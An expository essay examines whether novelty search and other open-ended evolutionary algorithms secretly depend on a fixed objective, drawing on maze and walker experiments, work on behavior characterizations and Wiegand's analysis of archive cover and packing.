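# Does open-ended search hide a fixed objective?

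## The claim that search can do without an objective, and the charge that it cannot

A search algorithm makes candidates, tests them and uses the results to decide what to make next. The candidates may be robot controllers, pictures, computer programs or proofs. Usually someone first writes an objective, a rule that scores each candidate by how close it comes to a desired result. Open-ended search tries to keep producing new and worthwhile things without an objective. It is modeled on biological evolution, which has produced new kinds of organisms for billions of years without anyone setting it a target.

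The best-known algorithm said to search without an objective is novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, computer scientists then at the University of Central Florida, introduced in 2008. It rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier candidates and never for getting closer to a goal. Critics reply that such systems still have a hidden objective, meaning a part that functions as an objective without being called one. On their view, this part is the measure of difference, the rules for what the system keeps, or the judge who decides what is interesting.

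### A robot in a maze

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) search for an artificial neural network that can steer a robot through a maze from start to exit within a fixed time. The robot has six rangefinders, which measure the distance to the nearest obstacle in six directions, and four radar sensors that together act as a compass toward the exit. The network, a web of weighted connections between sensors and motors, uses these readings to turn and drive the robot.

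An evolutionary algorithm looks for that network by keeping a population of them (250 in this experiment), running each through the maze, scoring it, and letting the high scorers reproduce with small random changes. Researchers in the field call the score fitness. For a maze the obvious fitness is

f = b − d

where d is the distance between the robot and the exit when time runs out, and b is a constant that keeps every score positive. This is an objective in the plainest sense.

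This works well on an empty floor, where every step toward the exit raises f, but it can fail when there are walls. Suppose a dead-end corridor stops just short of the exit, and the true route begins by leading away from it. A robot that drives into the dead end and halts 20 units from the exit scores b − 20. Another robot has learned the first turn of the true route but runs out of time 90 units away, so it scores b − 90 and leaves no offspring. The algorithm then breeds from the robot in the dead end, and small changes to that robot's network only lower the score. The search has reached a local optimum, a point that scores higher than all its neighbors but lower than some point farther away.

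Deception occurs when raising the score leads the search away from the desired result. The robot that died out was a stepping stone, an intermediate find that makes a later one reachable, though the two may not look alike. Lehman and Stanley illustrate deception with a woven finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart looks like progress but tightens the trap, and the way out is to push them together, which looks like getting more stuck.

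Lehman and Stanley deliberately define deception loosely, calling a problem deceptive when a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable time. They chose this wording to place the fault in the score instead of the algorithm that climbs it. A critic can object that whether a point is a local optimum depends on which candidates lie next to it, and that this is determined by the encoding, not the score. The encoding is the format for writing candidates, and it determines what the search can express and what it reaches easily. Here the encoding came from NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which starts with small networks and adds nodes and connections over the generations, so simple controllers tend to appear before complicated ones. Lehman and Stanley grant that the encoding, the settings and the mutation rules all shape the search landscape.

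Novelty search keeps this machinery and replaces f. It needs a behavior characterization, the list of measurements by which the system decides whether two candidates behave differently. In the maze the list holds only the robot's final position. The novelty score of a robot x is then its average distance, in those measurements, from its k nearest neighbors:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

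The neighbors μ come from the current population and from an archive of past finds. A robot whose novelty passes a threshold enters the archive, which lowers the reward for ending up near the same spot again. The first robot into the dead end scores well, but the two-hundredth scores badly, and by then robots score higher by taking the corridor that leads away from the exit. This procedure solved the harder of two mazes in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 for f.

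The novelty score does not depend on the exit, but the experiment still uses it. The robot's radar points at the exit, and the program checks whether each robot has reached it so that the search can stop when one does.

### The claim

*Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) presented novelty search as a bridge between machine learning, where researchers wanted a way around deception, and artificial life, where they wanted simulated worlds that keep producing new things. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) proposed the general hypothesis that most ambitious objectives "do not illuminate a path to themselves."

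According to this argument, a fitness score is a guess about how far a candidate is from the goal, and the guess is usually good when the goal is one step away. As the goal gets more remote, more intermediate steps lead to it and fewer of them resemble it. Flatworms are among our ancestors, for example, but nobody screening animals for resemblance to humans would have kept one. The score is therefore least informative for remote goals, where the search most needs guidance. Standard remedies do not remove the difficulty. Some spread the population out or score several objectives at once, but they still rely on scores that may be misleading. Others train the system on a graded series of tasks, which requires the designer to know the stepping stones in advance.

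Lehman and Stanley also argue that a search with a single fixed goal cannot go on forever, because either the goal is deceptive and progress halts, or it is not and invention stops once the search meets the goal. The maze results neither support nor undermine this argument, since they measure how often a search reaches one particular place. The argument holds only for goals that can be completed, such as reaching the exit of a maze. No candidate ever completes "walk farther" or "leave more descendants", so showing that a search for either must stall takes a further argument.

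In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman (2015) extend the hypothesis to science funding, schooling and careers. Their usual example is the computer. The first electronic computers used vacuum tubes, whose developers were not trying to build computers. Stanley takes the example further in a podcast interview (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of Episode 130*). If the cleverest people of 5,000 years ago were told that a computer is possible and set to work on it, he argues, they would not build one. They would not find the stepping stones either, since nothing about computation suggests electricity.

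Proponents of the thesis acknowledge its limits. FoAM's page of extracts from the book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* includes the concession that modest objectives, a stepping stone away, are fine. Stanley tells Rutt that nobody should expect to solve a chosen problem by following what is interesting. He says that something may come of it, but there is no guarantee, and people who cannot bear the risk should not take it.

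The historical examples are limited evidence because they are successes picked out afterwards. The story of the vacuum tube shows that an invention made for one purpose can serve another, but not how often unguided curiosity leads nowhere. The inventors also had goals of their own, in radio and elsewhere. Lehman and Stanley accept this. In their account, technology, mathematics and art advance through many differing individual aims, but the system as a whole has no single objective. They say the same of Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures from one another's pictures. A critic who finds a goal somewhere inside an open-ended system has therefore not yet shown that the whole system has one.

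### The charge in three strengths

Critics often run together several complaints that need different evidence.

The weak charge is that every search has some built-in preference. This is true, and Lehman and Stanley acknowledge it, writing that choosing the novelty measure "biases the search in a fundamentally different way" from choosing a fitness function. The 2008 paper also compares adjusting the novelty measure to adjusting the fitness function. Even when they gave every network a random score in a control experiment, the search favored small networks early on, because NEAT starts small. A preference that comes before any evidence is usually called an inductive bias. But if having a bias counts as having an objective, then every possible procedure has one, and the word no longer distinguishes the maze score from any other bias.

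The middle charge adds that the designer fixes the preference and that this preference limits what the search can find. If final position is the only measurement, the system counts two robots that reach the same corner by different routes as the same robot, however long the search runs. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that their search could keep finding new end points indefinitely, each at a slightly different coordinate, and that a person watching would see a robot that keeps stopping somewhere else in a maze.

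The same charge applies to much newer systems. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) proposes a loop in which software designs psychology experiments, fits theories to the results and uses a critic model, a language model acting as judge, to choose which findings are interesting enough to pursue. Humans still define the problem, the range of tasks the software can express, the family of models it can fit, the principles of evaluation and the expected shape of a theory. According to the paper, a fully autonomous version would also need an objective for the process of discovery itself. The loop can still be useful, and a narrow range may be just what a laboratory wants, but its findings fall within limits that people set beforehand.

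The strong charge is that open-ended search is ordinary optimization under another name. On this view, novelty search breeds from the highest-scoring candidates, as any evolutionary algorithm does, but the score measures novelty. Its inventors' wording supports the critic. According to the 2008 paper, the algorithm "explicitly maximizes novelty", and in the 2011 journal article the maze is solved when "finding novel behavior is the objective." *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge* goes further, identifying "a clear pair of objectives" at the level of the archive in simplified versions of the algorithm.

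Lehman and Stanley reply that an objective, as their field has used the word, describes a region of the search space where the designer wants the search to go. Novelty favors no region, since it depends on what the search has already found and changes constantly. They expect the dispute over the word to continue and ask only that scientific language distinguish between different things. This is a reasonable answer to the strong charge if "ordinary optimization" means climbing a fixed landscape. It doesn't answer the middle charge, because a changing score based on a fixed list of measurements still leaves out everything not on the list.

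### Hertzmann's objection

Stanley and Lehman present Elvis Presley's sound, which came out of playing around in the studio, as a discovery made without an objective. Aaron Hertzmann, who works on painting algorithms at Adobe Research, disagrees in *Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting* (2022). He argues that Elvis and his band did have an objective, which was to record a good song, and that everything unplanned happened in pursuit of it. They stated this objective at a much higher level than the goals programmers usually write down.

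His other examples fit the pattern. Paul McCartney improvised on his guitar until he found the tune of "Get Back". The Beatles then considered making it a protest song about immigration policy and dropped the idea, but they still aimed to make a good song. The mathematician Michael Atiyah said that he never began with a particular goal except to understand mathematics. Hertzmann accepts that "open-ended" may describe why a person takes up painting, but argues that making a given picture has an objective.

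Hertzmann proposes to treat such aims as underspecified problems, which have many valid solutions that differ in style, medium and emphasis. Examples are "Paint me a nice picture of this tree in any style" and "prove an interesting theorem". To turn the painting request into an algorithm, a programmer would need a model of how people perceive and judge pictures, and would then optimize against it. Hertzmann calls building that model a grand challenge. He also doubts that open-ended search has yet produced a distinct kind of algorithm, since he considers novelty search in a maze essentially a variant of the rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT). RRT, a standard route planner from 1998, grows a branching set of paths by repeatedly extending the nearest branch toward a randomly chosen point.

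Novelty search does resemble RRT, but the resemblance supports him less than it seems to. Basic RRT spreads into unvisited space and uses the destination only to tell when it has finished, much as novelty search uses the exit.

The point about Elvis is harder to dismiss, and whether it succeeds depends on whether "make a good song" can serve as an objective. Stanley's definition in the Rutt interview requires a specific goal and a measure of progress toward it. "A good song" supplies neither, since a band cannot use it to score a half-finished riff or to decide whether to speed up or change key. Hertzmann partly concedes this when he insists that even a perfect model of the viewer would not be enough without a well-designed process of exploration. So both sides agree that the high-level goal does not determine the steps toward it. They also agree on what is missing. Stanley says that nobody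 can write the equation for interestingness and that novelty is the second-best stand-in for it, while Hertzmann wants a model of artistic judgment that nobody has built. If someone built that model and froze it before the search began, Hertzmann would have his objective. It is less clear that he would have one if the judgment shifted during the work, as the Beatles' did about what their song was for.

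### Four questions to put to each part

We can check each part of a system (novelty measure, archive rule, encoding, environment or judge) for the features of an ordinary objective. This is more useful than arguing over the word "objective", which settles little. Four features matter, and the maze score f = b − d has all of them.

- Is it fixed before the run? Yes. The experimenter writes the formula and places the exit before the first robot moves, and nothing that the robots do can alter either.
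- Does it name an end state? Yes, the one in which d is zero. In practice Lehman and Stanley counted any robot that finished within five units of the exit as a solution.
- Does it rank candidates the same way whatever came before? Yes. A robot that halts 20 units from the exit beats one that halts 90 units away in the first generation and in the five-hundredth, even if thousands of robots have already halted in that dead end. This is why the dead end stays attractive.
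- Does it bound what can ever be produced? Yes. No score can exceed b. Once a robot stands on the exit, f gives no reason to prefer any further robot to it, however differently that robot drives.

The three charges need different answers. A search can have a built-in preference even with four "no" answers, so the weak charge is easy to defend but proves little. The middle charge requires some part of the search to be fixed before the run and to limit what the search can produce. For the strong charge, most importantly, that part must also rank candidates the same way regardless of what came before, because a fixed ranking makes the search a climb up one hill.

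The answer to all four questions is not yes for every ordinary objective. For a simulated two-legged walker, Lehman and Stanley used the squared distance from the starting point as fitness. That rule is fixed beforehand and its ranking never changes, but it names no end state, because a walker can always go farther. The score has no upper limit either. In that experiment, the robot's body, the simulated physics and a 15-second time limit restricted how far the walker could go.

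## Novelty search and the choice of what counts as different behavior

Critics looking for a hidden objective in novelty search usually start with the behavior characterization, because it replaces the distance to the exit in f. The characterization is a list of measurements that the person applying the algorithm normally picks by hand before the first run. A candidate then counts as new only if it differs in something on the list.

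### One round of the algorithm

In each round, the program runs every candidate and records its behavior, which in the maze is the two coordinates of where the robot stopped. It scores each candidate by the average distance between its behavior and those of its k nearest neighbors. It then breeds from the highest scorers and archives any candidate whose score exceeds the threshold.

Lehman and Stanley set k to 15 and used the squared distance between end points. In *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*, Gomes, Mariano and Christensen later tested six values of k between 1 and 199 in six mazes, with 200 robots per generation. For every type of archive they tried, a k of 15 gave the best success rate or one statistically indistinguishable from it. The speed at which the archive grew made no significant difference to success. They used end position as the behavior characterization throughout,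 and they call the choice of this characterization the most crucial aspect of novelty search.

A small example shows why. Suppose k = 1 and the archive holds three end points: (0,0), (10,0) and (10,10). Three new robots stop at the points in the table.

| New end point | Nearest stored point | Score with both coordinates | Score with the first coordinate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5,1) | (0,0) or (10,0) | 5.1 | 5 |
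| (1,10) | (10,10) | 9 | 1 |
| (0,10) | (0,0) or (10,10) | 10 | 0 |

If the experimenter records both coordinates, the robot at (1,10) gets a novelty score of 9 and the robot at (5,1) gets 5.1. If the experimenter records only the first coordinate, the scores become 1 and 5, which reverses the ranking even though the robots, the maze and the formula are the same. Squaring the distances changes the scores but not the ranking.

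The last row is more troubling. Suppose the exit is at (0,10). A robot that reaches it earns the highest score in the table under one list, but scores zero under the other because its first coordinate matches that of a stored robot at (0,0). The program would still stop, since it checks for arrival separately. But robots that came near the exit would also have scored almost zero, so the search would have been unlikely to breed from them.

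The archive can also reorder candidates, whereas f always ranks two end points in the same order. If both coordinates count and the threshold is 6, (1,10) enters the archive and (5,1) does not. Before (1,10) enters, a newcomer at (2,10) would score 8 and beat the robot at (5,1). Afterwards, the newcomer would score 1 and lose.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery*, formally define the quantity to maximize so that it depends on the archive as well as on the candidate. They call the resulting shifting landscape an important distinction from optimization with a fixed objective. Their definition takes the mapping from candidates to behaviors as given. In the example, then, the order of candidates can change with the archive, which the run produces, or with the list of measurements, which a person chooses in advance.

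### What the 2011 experiments varied

In Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, objective-based search in 3, and a control that gave every robot a random score in 4. So on that map, selecting for closeness to the exit worked no better than random selection. The successful novelty runs needed about 35,000 robot trials on average, out of 250,000 allowed. On an easier maze, novelty search and objective-based search both succeeded in all 40 runs, but the objective took about three times as many trials (56,334 against 18,274). Random selection succeeded in 21 runs.

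They then changed the setup piece by piece, and these variations are more relevant than the main result to the claim that the search hides an objective.

One variation removed two outer walls of the hard maze, so that a robot could drive off into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, and objective-based search in 2 of 100, which is not a significant difference. Outside the maze, a robot can stop somewhere new just by drifting off at a slightly different angle, so learning to get around walls brings no extra reward. Inside the closed maze, there are only so many places to stop, and the exit is one of them, so the outer walls had been helping novelty search get robots there.

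Lehman and Stanley also tried recording the robot's position at up to 200 moments, which describes each behavior with 400 numbers instead of two. Performance did not drop significantly, even though this gave the search many more meandering routes to explore. They attribute this to NEAT, which starts with small networks that cannot produce very erratic driving. Making the description coarser did little harm either. They laid a grid over the maze and treated robots that stopped in the same square as identical. Even with 16 squares, the worst case, the search needed only about three times as many trials as before. Across all 960 runs with various grids, only four failed to solve the maze within 500,000 trials.

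Using the objective as the behavior characterization was the only change that did serious damage. The objective was the robot's fitness, in effect its distance from the exit, so the search looked for robots whose distance was unlike any seen before. It solved 11 of 40 runs. The paper reports that objective-based search solved 4 of 40 runs in this comparison but 3 of 40 in its main result, and the conclusion is the same with either figure. All places at the same distance from the exit lie on a circle around it, so this characterization treats them as one behavior. A robot that has found the first turn of the true route may then count as a copy of a robot stuck in an unrelated corner. Lehman and Stanley conclude that merging behaviors does harm when it hides stepping stones, however many measurements the characterization includes.

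Their other experiment used the two-legged walker, a simulated body with six movable joint axes. Its network receives only two inputs, which signal whether each foot is touching the ground. The objective scored only the squared distance covered, while for novelty search they recorded the offset of the body's center of mass from its starting point once a second. Over 50 runs, the best walkers covered 4.04 meters on average with novelty search and 2.88 with the objective. The single best walker covered 13.7 meters with novelty search and 6.8 with the objective. More than 40 percent of the runs with the objective got stuck in a gait of fewer than four steps, a local optimum of that score. Novelty search found a repeating gait in 80 percent of its runs.

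This result is weaker evidence for search without an objective than the maze result, because the fitness can be computed from the measurements used to score novelty. Each recorded number is a squared offset with its sign kept, so the absolute values of the last two add up to the squared distance from the start, which is exactly the fitness. A robot that walks much farther than all its predecessors therefore differs greatly from every one of them in these measurements and always earns a high novelty score. A robot can also score well by falling over in a new way, but the novelty score still rewards large distance records, even though it was supposed to ignore distance.

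### Fitting the measure to the domain

Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that someone has to choose the measure of behavior, which they write "must be fitted to the domain". They justify using the robot's end position by saying that "what is important is reaching a certain location" and that how the robot gets there matters less. That is a judgment about the task, and someone who wanted robots with unusual driving styles would have recorded something else.

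Later studies followed this advice. In *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics*, Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014) collected the lists of behavior traits that earlier robotics studies had used. Most are short and closely tied to the task, such as the height, mass and number of joints of a simulated creature, or which of seven light switches a robot has activated. Gomes et al. warn that choosing traits by intuition, as these studies did, can bias the search, since the experimenter may not know beforehand which traits matter for a solution.

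One of their test tasks shows how close a hand-made list can come to an objective. A group of robots must take turns at a single charging station. The objective adds the number of robots that survive to their average energy as a fraction of the maximum, then divides by the number of robots plus one. The hand-made behavior characterization consists of the number of survivors, their average energy, their average speed and their average distance from the station. The first two measures are also the ones the objective uses. But novelty search alone doesn't favor high values of them over low ones, so a group whose batteries all run flat earns a high novelty score the first time it happens.

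They propose to derive the list mechanically. The experimenter describes the robots, objects and walls in a standard format, and a program extracts features such as the size of each group, its spread and its distance from other groups. An optional step multiplies each feature by 0.25 plus its mutual information with the objective's score, which measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the score. In three group tasks the derived lists performed about as well as the hand-made ones, though selection in those tasks also used the objective directly. The optional weights put the objective's scores into the formula for difference, so a critic no longer has to infer a hidden objective. But the weights don't indicate a direction either, since a feature that reliably predicts failure gets as much weight as one that reliably predicts success.

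Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) give the most detailed critique in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, where they examine what makes one behavior characterization better than another. They introduce descendant fitness probability, which is how likely a candidate's descendants are to reach each level of fitness after mutating for a number of generations without selection. They argue that a good characterization gives candidates with the same probabilities the same behavior, because exploring from both wastes trials, and gives candidates with very different probabilities different behaviors.

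They tested this on a grid of 100 by 100 cells. Each candidate was a set of four points that started in one corner, and the goal was to move the first point to the opposite corner. The other three points did not affect the goal. When the list included all four points, 29 of 70 runs failed within two million trials. When it included only the first point, the search took 63,440 trials on average.

Folding the grid along the diagonal from start to goal turns pairs of cells such as (20,70) and (70,20), which are equally far from the goal, into a single behavior. This reduced the average number of trials to 27,427. Folding it along the other diagonal removes just as many behaviors, but only 6 of 70 runs then reached the goal. The second fold puts the goal corner on top of the starting corner, so a candidate that reaches the goal counts as behaving the same as the candidates the search began with.

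A designer has to know something about where the goal is to tell whether treating different behaviors as the same will help or badly hurt the search. Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that finding a good behavior characterization may be as hard as solving the original problem. They call it ironic that a method meant to work independently of fitness depends on knowledge "inherently connected to it".

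Their theory was less reliable at predicting which list would work better on realistic mazes, where nobody can compute descendant fitness probabilities and they had to use stand-ins. They compared a list with the robot's final position against a list with eight positions along its route. On the easier of Lehman and Stanley's mazes, the short list won, as they had predicted. On the hard maze there was no difference, which they suggest is because the robot's positions at different moments were so strongly correlated that the extra numbers added little. This is an alternative to Lehman and Stanley's explanation of why 400 numbers did no harm, though it does not rule theirs out. On a star-shaped maze of their own design, the short list did much worse, contrary to their prediction. They suspect that the maze's narrow corridors trapped many different robots at nearly the same spot.

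These experiments count the trials needed to reach a goal, so a good list by that measure must relate to the goal. They show convincingly that novelty search needs knowledge of the problem when someone uses it to solve one, but not that a search run with no problem in mind has a hidden goal, because without the goal corner neither fold would be the wrong one.

### Whether end position gives away the exit

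Defenders of novelty search can reply that a list of end positions contains no information about where the exit is. One way to test this reply is to move the exit to another corner, which changes d and f but not the novelty score. Under novelty search, the experimenter has to update only the robot's compass and the stopping test. Broad coverage of the floor would be useful wherever the exit was.

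The 2011 experiments support the reply. The list that used the exit's location, by recording the robot's distance from it, worked far worse than end position. Search using end position also rarely succeeded without the outer walls, which would be odd if that measurement guided the search toward the exit.

The test comes out differently if the kind of goal changes. Suppose the robot must take the shortest route, or press a switch on the way. Successes and failures can then share an end position, and someone has to write a new list. Choosing end position therefore selects a family of goals, those about where the robot stops, and treats them all alike. Kistemaker and Whiteson make a similar distinction when they write that the designer has to know which features of behavior affect fitness, but not how they affect it. This requires less knowledge than an objective does, but still a good deal.

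How much the choice of what counts as different behavior reveals about the goal depends on how many possible goals are in the family. The closed maze has only 16 squares to tell apart, so a search that keeps looking for an unvisited square will soon try the one with the exit. Knowing the right family is then nearly as good as knowing the goal, because the search can feasibly cover every goal in it. Without the outer walls, the family has no limit, and knowing it helps little.

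We can answer the four questions from the previous section for a hand-made behavior characterization. It is fixed before the run and specifies no end state. It does not rank candidates by itself, because a ranking also depends on the archive, which changes. The walker comes closest to an exception, because its reward for distance records is permanent. The characterization does limit what the search can build on. Robots with unusual routes still turn up by chance, but they score no higher for it, so the search does not favor them for breeding. This supports the middle charge, that a designer's preference narrows the search, but not the strong one.

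### A distance that needs no list

In *Agent Spaces*, Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021) regard the designer's freedom as a defect, because what the search explores, how much diversity it achieves and how well its results perform all depend on the designer's beliefs. If everyone fitted the measure to the domain, they argue, it would be "virtually impossible to disentangle" novelty search from the problems and the people involved. A result like 39 out of 40, for example, reflects both the algorithm and the experimenter's insight into mazes, and we can't tell from the figure alone how much each contributed.

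The first replacement they consider, which they call primitive behavior, compares two agents (any controllers that choose actions) by the actions each would take in a chosen set of situations. This works for any task, but someone still has to choose the situations and decide how much each counts. It can also count two agents as different because of how they would act in a situation that neither ever meets.

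So they go a step further and let an agent's own experience supply the situations. The distance between agents b and c, measured from the standpoint of agent a, is

d_a(b, c) = average over a's runs of [ω(0)·D₀ + ω(1)·D₁ + ω(2)·D₂ + …]

Here Dₜ is the difference between the actions that b and c would take at step t of a run that a controls, and ω(t) is a discount weight whose total over all steps is finite. When a is one of the two agents compared, the distance is zero only if they act alike in every situation that a has a real chance of meeting. Raisbeck and colleagues prove that agents close by this measure produce similar runs over any fixed number of steps, and that under common conditions the expected reward changes smoothly from one agent to its neighbors. In follow-up work they used the distance for novelty search. This search performed about as well as Evolution Strategies, a standard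 optimizer that works without a model of the task, on problems that need little exploration, and better on problems that need a lot.

This removes the list of measurements, but someone still has to choose how to measure the difference between two actions and how much to discount later steps. Suppose that b differs from a only in its first action, that c differs from a only in its second and third, and that every difference counts as 1. If the weight halves at each step, b lies at distance 1 from a and c at distance 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, so b is more novel. If the weight shrinks by only a tenth at each step, c lies at 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 and is more novel. Changing the discount reverses the ranking, as dropping a coordinate did in the maze example. The theorems in *Agent Spaces* mostly concern which agents count as close in the limit, and they hold for either discount, but a novelty score depends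 on the size of the distance.

A general distance also has drawbacks, because it counts every difference in action, even a wobble that leaves the robot in the same place. Gomes and colleagues object that generic measures built from raw sensor and motor readings are only weakly related to the task, so the space of possible behaviors becomes very large and the search can suffer. The grid experiment with three irrelevant points shows how severe this effect can be. Long lists of measurements also create a mathematical problem. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2021) point out in *BR-NS* that with many dimensions, the nearest and farthest neighbors of a point are often almost equally distant, so a score based on nearest neighbors carries little information. They note that most lists in the literature have fewer than eight entries. A designer who refuses to choose a few measurements therefore gives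 up much of the method's efficiency and still ends up with a preference for differences in action over differences in result.

### Learned behavior characterizations

Another way to avoid having the designer choose the list is to have a neural network learn it during the search. Antoine Cully's AURORA, from 2019, is an early example. The usual tool is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input after compressing it into a few numbers in a narrow middle layer. The search uses those numbers as the behavior characterization. AURORA uses them to decide where each new solution belongs in a grid of stored ones. Such grids are typical of quality-diversity methods, which collect many different solutions and keep the best of each kind.

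*Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (Paolo, Coninx and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to novelty search in a system called STAX. The program runs each candidate and records the sensor readings. An autoencoder compresses these observations into a short description, and the program computes novelty from the descriptions in the usual way. It also computes surprise, which is the error the autoencoder makes in reproducing the observations. A large error suggests that the search has seldom encountered similar observations. Selection uses both scores. At intervals the program retrains the autoencoder on the current population and the stored solutions, then updates the descriptions to match. When a candidate earns a reward, a separate local search tries to improve that candidate.

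Paolo and colleagues tested STAX on three tasks with rare rewards. It performed about as well as existing methods with much less prior information about the task. They also cite work by Hagg and colleagues in which learned descriptions led to more diverse solutions than hand-made ones. That finding is encouraging, but the comparison also depends on someone's choice of how to measure diversity.

In such a system, the list changes each time the autoencoder retrains, but the procedure that produces it is fixed before the run. The designer now chooses parts of that procedure rather than the list itself, including which sensors feed the autoencoder and how many numbers its middle layer holds. Nothing the sensors miss can enter the description, and the size of the middle layer determines how much it must leave out.

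The training criterion determines what gets left out. An autoencoder is trained to minimize its reproduction error, so it uses its few numbers to encode whatever accounts for most of the variation in its input. If the input is a picture from a camera above the maze, in which the robot covers a few dozen pixels and a moving shadow covers thousands, the most effective way to reduce the error is to encode the shadow. The search would then reward robots for stopping under new shadows.

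The autoencoder's training data also influence what counts as different behavior, and those data come from the search itself. If the first thousand walkers all fall over, the autoencoder learns to distinguish one fall from another before it has data on anything else. Its descriptions then affect which candidates breed, and those candidates supply the next round of training data. The surprise score works against this loop, because a walker that stays upright will be hard to reconstruct at first and will therefore score well. Retraining also helps, but even with both, the result still depends on where the search started.

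Learning also cannot provide the kind of knowledge that Kistemaker and Whiteson found most valuable. An autoencoder can discover that two measurements always rise and fall together and keep only one of them, but it cannot discover that (20,70) and (70,20) have equal prospects. The two cells look different, and their equality depends on a goal that is not used in training. A learned list depends less on the objective than a good hand-made list does, so it may be less useful for reaching that objective.

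Some systems learn how to score novelty, but the experimenters still choose the list of measurements that describes a behavior. In BR-NS, Salehi and colleagues replace the archive with two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to copy its output on every behavior the search has produced. Where their outputs still differ, the behavior is probably new, so the size of the difference serves as the novelty score. For the maze, the experimenters described behavior by the robot's end position, as in 2011. For a simulated four-legged robot that had to visit three regions of a larger maze, they used its location at 16 moments along the way, which suits a task about the places a robot passes through.

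Experimenters face the same kind of decision again in fully learned systems when something goes wrong. If the search favors robots because their shadows look new, the experimenter has to mask out the shadows, move the camera or change the training criterion, and each of these fixes requires a judgment about which differences between robots matter.

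## What novelty search optimizes when the whole archive is considered

Novelty search has no fixed objective for individual robots, but *The Objective of Simple Novelty Search* (Wiegand, 2020) argues that it has one for the archive as a whole. On this account, an ordinary evolutionary algorithm looks for a good candidate, while novelty search looks for a good archive, meaning one that covers the whole space without storing points that lie close together.

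### Cover and packing

Wiegand borrows two terms from the theory of nearest-neighbor methods, which classify a new case by its most similar stored cases. The cover of an archive is the largest distance from any point in the space to its nearest archived point. The packing is half the distance between the two closest archived points. A good archive has a small cover and a large packing. An archive is an ε-net if every point in the space lies within ε of it and its points are all more than ε apart.

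Suppose an archive of points on a line from 0 to 10 starts with the point 0. With k = 1 and a novelty threshold of 2, a candidate can enter only if it lies at least 2 away from every stored point. A candidate at 1 fails, then candidates at 3, 9 and 5.5 pass in that order.

| Archive | Cover | Packing (half the smallest distance) | Half the largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | none | none |
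| 0, 3 | 7 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0, 3, 9 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 0, 3, 5.5, 9 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 4.5 |

Now every point on the line lies within 1.75 of the archive, so no candidate can pass and the archive is full. With k = 1, the same reasoning applies in any space. The rule keeps stored points at least the threshold distance apart, and it runs out of candidates only when every other point is closer than that to a stored point. Ties aside, a full archive is therefore an ε-net with ε equal to the threshold, although the program contains no explicit instruction to build one. The net depends on the run, since candidates at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 would have filled the same line with six points.

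Bowman and Grindrod (2022), in *Desperately Searching for Something*, apply Wiegand's framework to a larger example. Their space contains all strings of 16 binary digits, and the distance between two strings is the number of places where they differ. The archive filled up at 478 strings, any two of which differ in at least four places, and the last few took the most work to find.

Standard novelty search averages the distances to several neighbors, which weakens the argument somewhat. With k = 3 and a threshold of 0.45, a candidate only 0.05 from one stored point still enters the archive if the next two nearest points are 0.7 away, because the average is 0.48. Bowman and Grindrod note that averaging could violate any packing requirement. But a region less than 0.45 across can hold at most three stored points, because a fourth would have three neighbors within 0.45. The cover still holds,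 because any rejected candidate must have a stored point within 0.45.

### The 2021 experiment

Unlike most novelty search, Wiegand's 2020 version had no separate population and drew its parents at random from the archive. In *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, he restored the population to see whether it would change the outcome.

Each candidate was a list of five unbounded numbers. Mutation changed each number by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. In every generation, μ parents produced λ children. A child entered the archive if its average distance to the three nearest points already there exceeded 0.45. The μ children farthest from the other children became the next parents. Wiegand tried seven settings of (μ, λ), from (2, 8) to (16, 32), and a control without a population, running 50 trials of 500 generations for each.

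He judged a search converged when packing overtook cover, which he took to mean that it was only adding points inside territory the archive already held. All seven population settings converged within the 500 generations. The version without a population did not, so he estimated its crossing point from fitted curves. He singles out (2, 8) as much faster than that version. His explanation is that a population can drift away from the archive's outer edge, while drawing parents from the archive gives points on the edge at least some chance to reproduce.

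Wiegand's search converges even though its space is unlimited and there is always somewhere new to go. Much of this odd result comes from how he measured packing. He defines packing by the two closest points in the archive, but his measurements, following the 2020 paper, use half the largest distance between any two points. The last two columns of the table show how much these can differ. Adding points can never reduce the largest distance, which measures how far the archive has spread, or increase the smallest. Wiegand writes that packing "starts small and grows", and his graph shows it growing, so the word "maximum" is unlikely to be a misprint.

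Under Wiegand's own definition, packing can never exceed cover. Packing is d/2, where d is the distance between the two closest stored points. The midpoint between those two points lies d/2 from each. No third stored point can be closer to the midpoint, because it would then be less than d from both, and the first two would not be the closest pair. The midpoint is therefore exactly d/2 from the archive, so cover is at least d/2. The crossing that Wiegand treats as convergence occurs only with the other estimator, once the archive is more than twice as wide as its cover. In the table this happens in the third row, while the archive still has room for another point.

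Wiegand's plotted cover estimates are also too small for the method he describes. He samples random points from a cube that extends 50 units in each direction along all five axes, and takes the largest distance from any of them to the archive. The labels on his graph's scale stop at 1.25. A run with eight children per generation produces 4,000 children, and balls of that radius around all of them would fill at most about 64,000 of the cube's volume of 10 billion. The plotted cover must therefore come from a smaller region or from a rescaling that he does not mention.

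The claim that the threshold pushes an archive toward a net follows from the rule, so it doesn't need an estimator. The comparison between settings and the claim that the search converges in unlimited space both depend entirely on the estimators. The 2020 result used the same estimators and is open to the same doubt.

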